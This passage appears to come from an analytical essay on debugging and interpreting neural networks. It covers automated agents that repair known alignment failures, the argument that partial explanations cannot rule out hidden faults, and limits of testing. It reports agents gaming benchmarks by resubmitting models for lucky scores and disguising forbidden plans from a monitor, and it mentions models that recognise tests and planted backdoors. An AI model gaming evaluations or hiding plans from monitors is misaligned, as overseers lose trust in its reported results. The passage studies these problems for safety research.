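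An agent investigating a model may have already read a published explanation of a similar fault. This helps if the explanation applies, but it also makes the agent's success on well-known faults poor evidence that it could diagnose a new one.

### Repairing a fault without explaining it

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner raise the question of whether a repair needs an explanation. They chose ten known failures, including sycophancy (flattering users' mistaken beliefs), deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one GPU, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

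The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks for the failure. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. If a method closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 of three gaps, the ordinary average is 0.47, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.04, or 0.34. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly harmed performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

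For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also improved a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and usually also reduced the failure in Petri's simulated conversations. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over.

The best methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on the seven failures for which the researchers had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores.

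This procedure did not require the agents to find out why a model flattered its users. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power-seeking, 95% trained it to prefer better answers to worse ones. For jailbreaks, the agents combined safety training with changes to a direction in the activations that earlier researchers had linked to refusal. Understanding the model's internals helped there, but the agents could get it from the literature.

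So a repair does not need an explanation, at least when the failure is well known and easy to measure. But the agents did need that measurement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that unknown or rare failures may have no benchmark, in which case the agents would have no score to improve.

A repair without an explanation is also harder to trust outside the tests. The models that Dubiński and colleagues retrained passed the standard tests for misalignment but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their original insecure-code training. Someone who knew the cause would have known to try such prompts. The unseen benchmark and the simulated conversations reduce this risk, but they test for versions of the failure that somebody has already imagined.

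The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, and in others it had imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these became a reported method. The monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and the true rate could be higher.

Honest mistakes may be the larger problem. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated safety research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then trust an unsafe model, even if no agent had tried to deceive them. Fixed benchmarks guard against this when researchers are checking whether flattery has decreased, but they are much less help in finding out whether anything else is wrong.

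### The completeness argument

The best case for the fifth premise concerns that last question. It runs as follows:

1. To show that a model has no serious fault, an engineer must rule out every harmful computation it could perform, including those nobody has thought of.
2. Labels describe a network's parts one at a time, but a harmful computation could consist of parts that each look harmless.
3. An explanation that covers most of a network leaves a remainder, and a small remainder may be enough to hold the fault.
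4. The fault may appear only on rare inputs, which nobody happens to examine.
5. A partial trace therefore cannot show that the model is safe, however accurate it is.

Nanda made a version of the second point in response to Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main meaning. According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately absurd because nobody reading the two labels would suspect such a plan.

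A dictionary of two million latents has about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ possible groups of three, which is too many to check. However, the parts of a plan can affect the output only if something later in the network responds to them together. If one later neuron did so, an engineer could find the combination by examining what drives that neuron, as Tigges and colleagues did when they grouped activations by their connections. The worry is more serious if many later parts each contribute a little to the response.

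The point about remainders is harder to answer, because explanations are usually measured by averages. Suppose an explanation omits a mechanism that matters at one token in a million, where leaving it out raises the loss by 10. The average loss rises by only 0.00001, which no researcher would notice. Much larger gaps are normal today. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reported that Anthropic's researchers said they had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contained and didn't know how they would tell if they had found them all.

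Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, asks how much of a model one would need to understand to be sure that it contained no mechanism for deception, and whether 90%, 99% or even 99.99% would be enough. In the comments, one reader suggests that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with anything hidden there. In one reply, a commenter agrees in principle but estimates that existing explanations account for only about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model that they cover. In another, a commenter objects that a part could count as "understood" by current standards and still hide something, because a sparse autoencoder's latents may not mean quite what researchers think and their exact activations can carry extra information. A stricter standard might fix this, but the commenter would still worry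 about what could emerge from many pieces that each make sense alone.

Theorists have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can plant faults in certain networks that no efficient method can find.

Testing a model from the outside is no better a route to certainty. Amodei observes that people find jailbreaks only by trying them, and hopes that looking inside models might make it possible to block them all systematically. Nanda once held a similar view of deception. He now thinks it applies an "isolated demand for rigor", because people who hold it notice the flaws in behavioural tests and overlook equally deep ones in interpretability. In an interview excerpted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and doesn't expect anything else to either.

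### The comparison with ordinary software

The completeness argument is sound, but it doesn't establish the strong claim that very large networks can't be debugged. Companies debug ordinary software every day without showing that it is free of bugs. Zeller repaired his sorting program without showing that it had no other faults. Similarly, if an engineer finds and removes the training examples that made a model answer in Russian, the possibility of an unrelated fault doesn't undo that work.

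A hidden fault in a capable AI model could do serious damage before anyone noticed, whereas an undiscovered bug in a photo editor might lose someone an afternoon's work. These higher stakes are a reason to ask for more than debugging before using such a model. Makers of aircraft control software, who also face high stakes, debug their programs in the ordinary way and then do a great deal of further work to show that the result is safe.

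That further work depends on specifications, which neural networks lack. A specification states what a component must do, so engineers can test the component alone and combine the results. For example, a sorting routine must return the numbers it is given in ascending order. For some small programs, engineers have proved mathematically that the code always meets its specification. Nobody specified what a neuron should do. Its label is a guess made after training, so an engineer who finds that the Colorado neuron also responds to tornadoes can't say whether it is broken. Even for the model as a whole, nobody has written down precisely what counts as a harmful answer to every possible request.

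Without specifications for the parts, engineers have to rely more on testing the whole model. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to be below 5%, n must be at least about 3/p. So it takes about three million random tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a model fails less than once in a million requests. A model that barely meets this standard could still fail about 1,000 times in a billion requests.

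The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. This assumption fails if the model can tell when it is being tested, or if a user searches for a prompt that works. Internal evidence can help here. Anthropic needed it to learn how often Claude Mythos Preview recognised a test without saying so.

For these reasons Nanda favours combining several imperfect methods, which he called a portfolio when speaking to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The benefit depends on whether the methods miss different faults. If two checks each catch 80% of serious faults, 4% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 20% do when both miss the same ones. Reading activations and questioning a model plausibly fail in different ways, which is a reason to use both even though questioning did better in AuditBench. But nobody has measured how much their misses overlap on faults that arose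 by accident.
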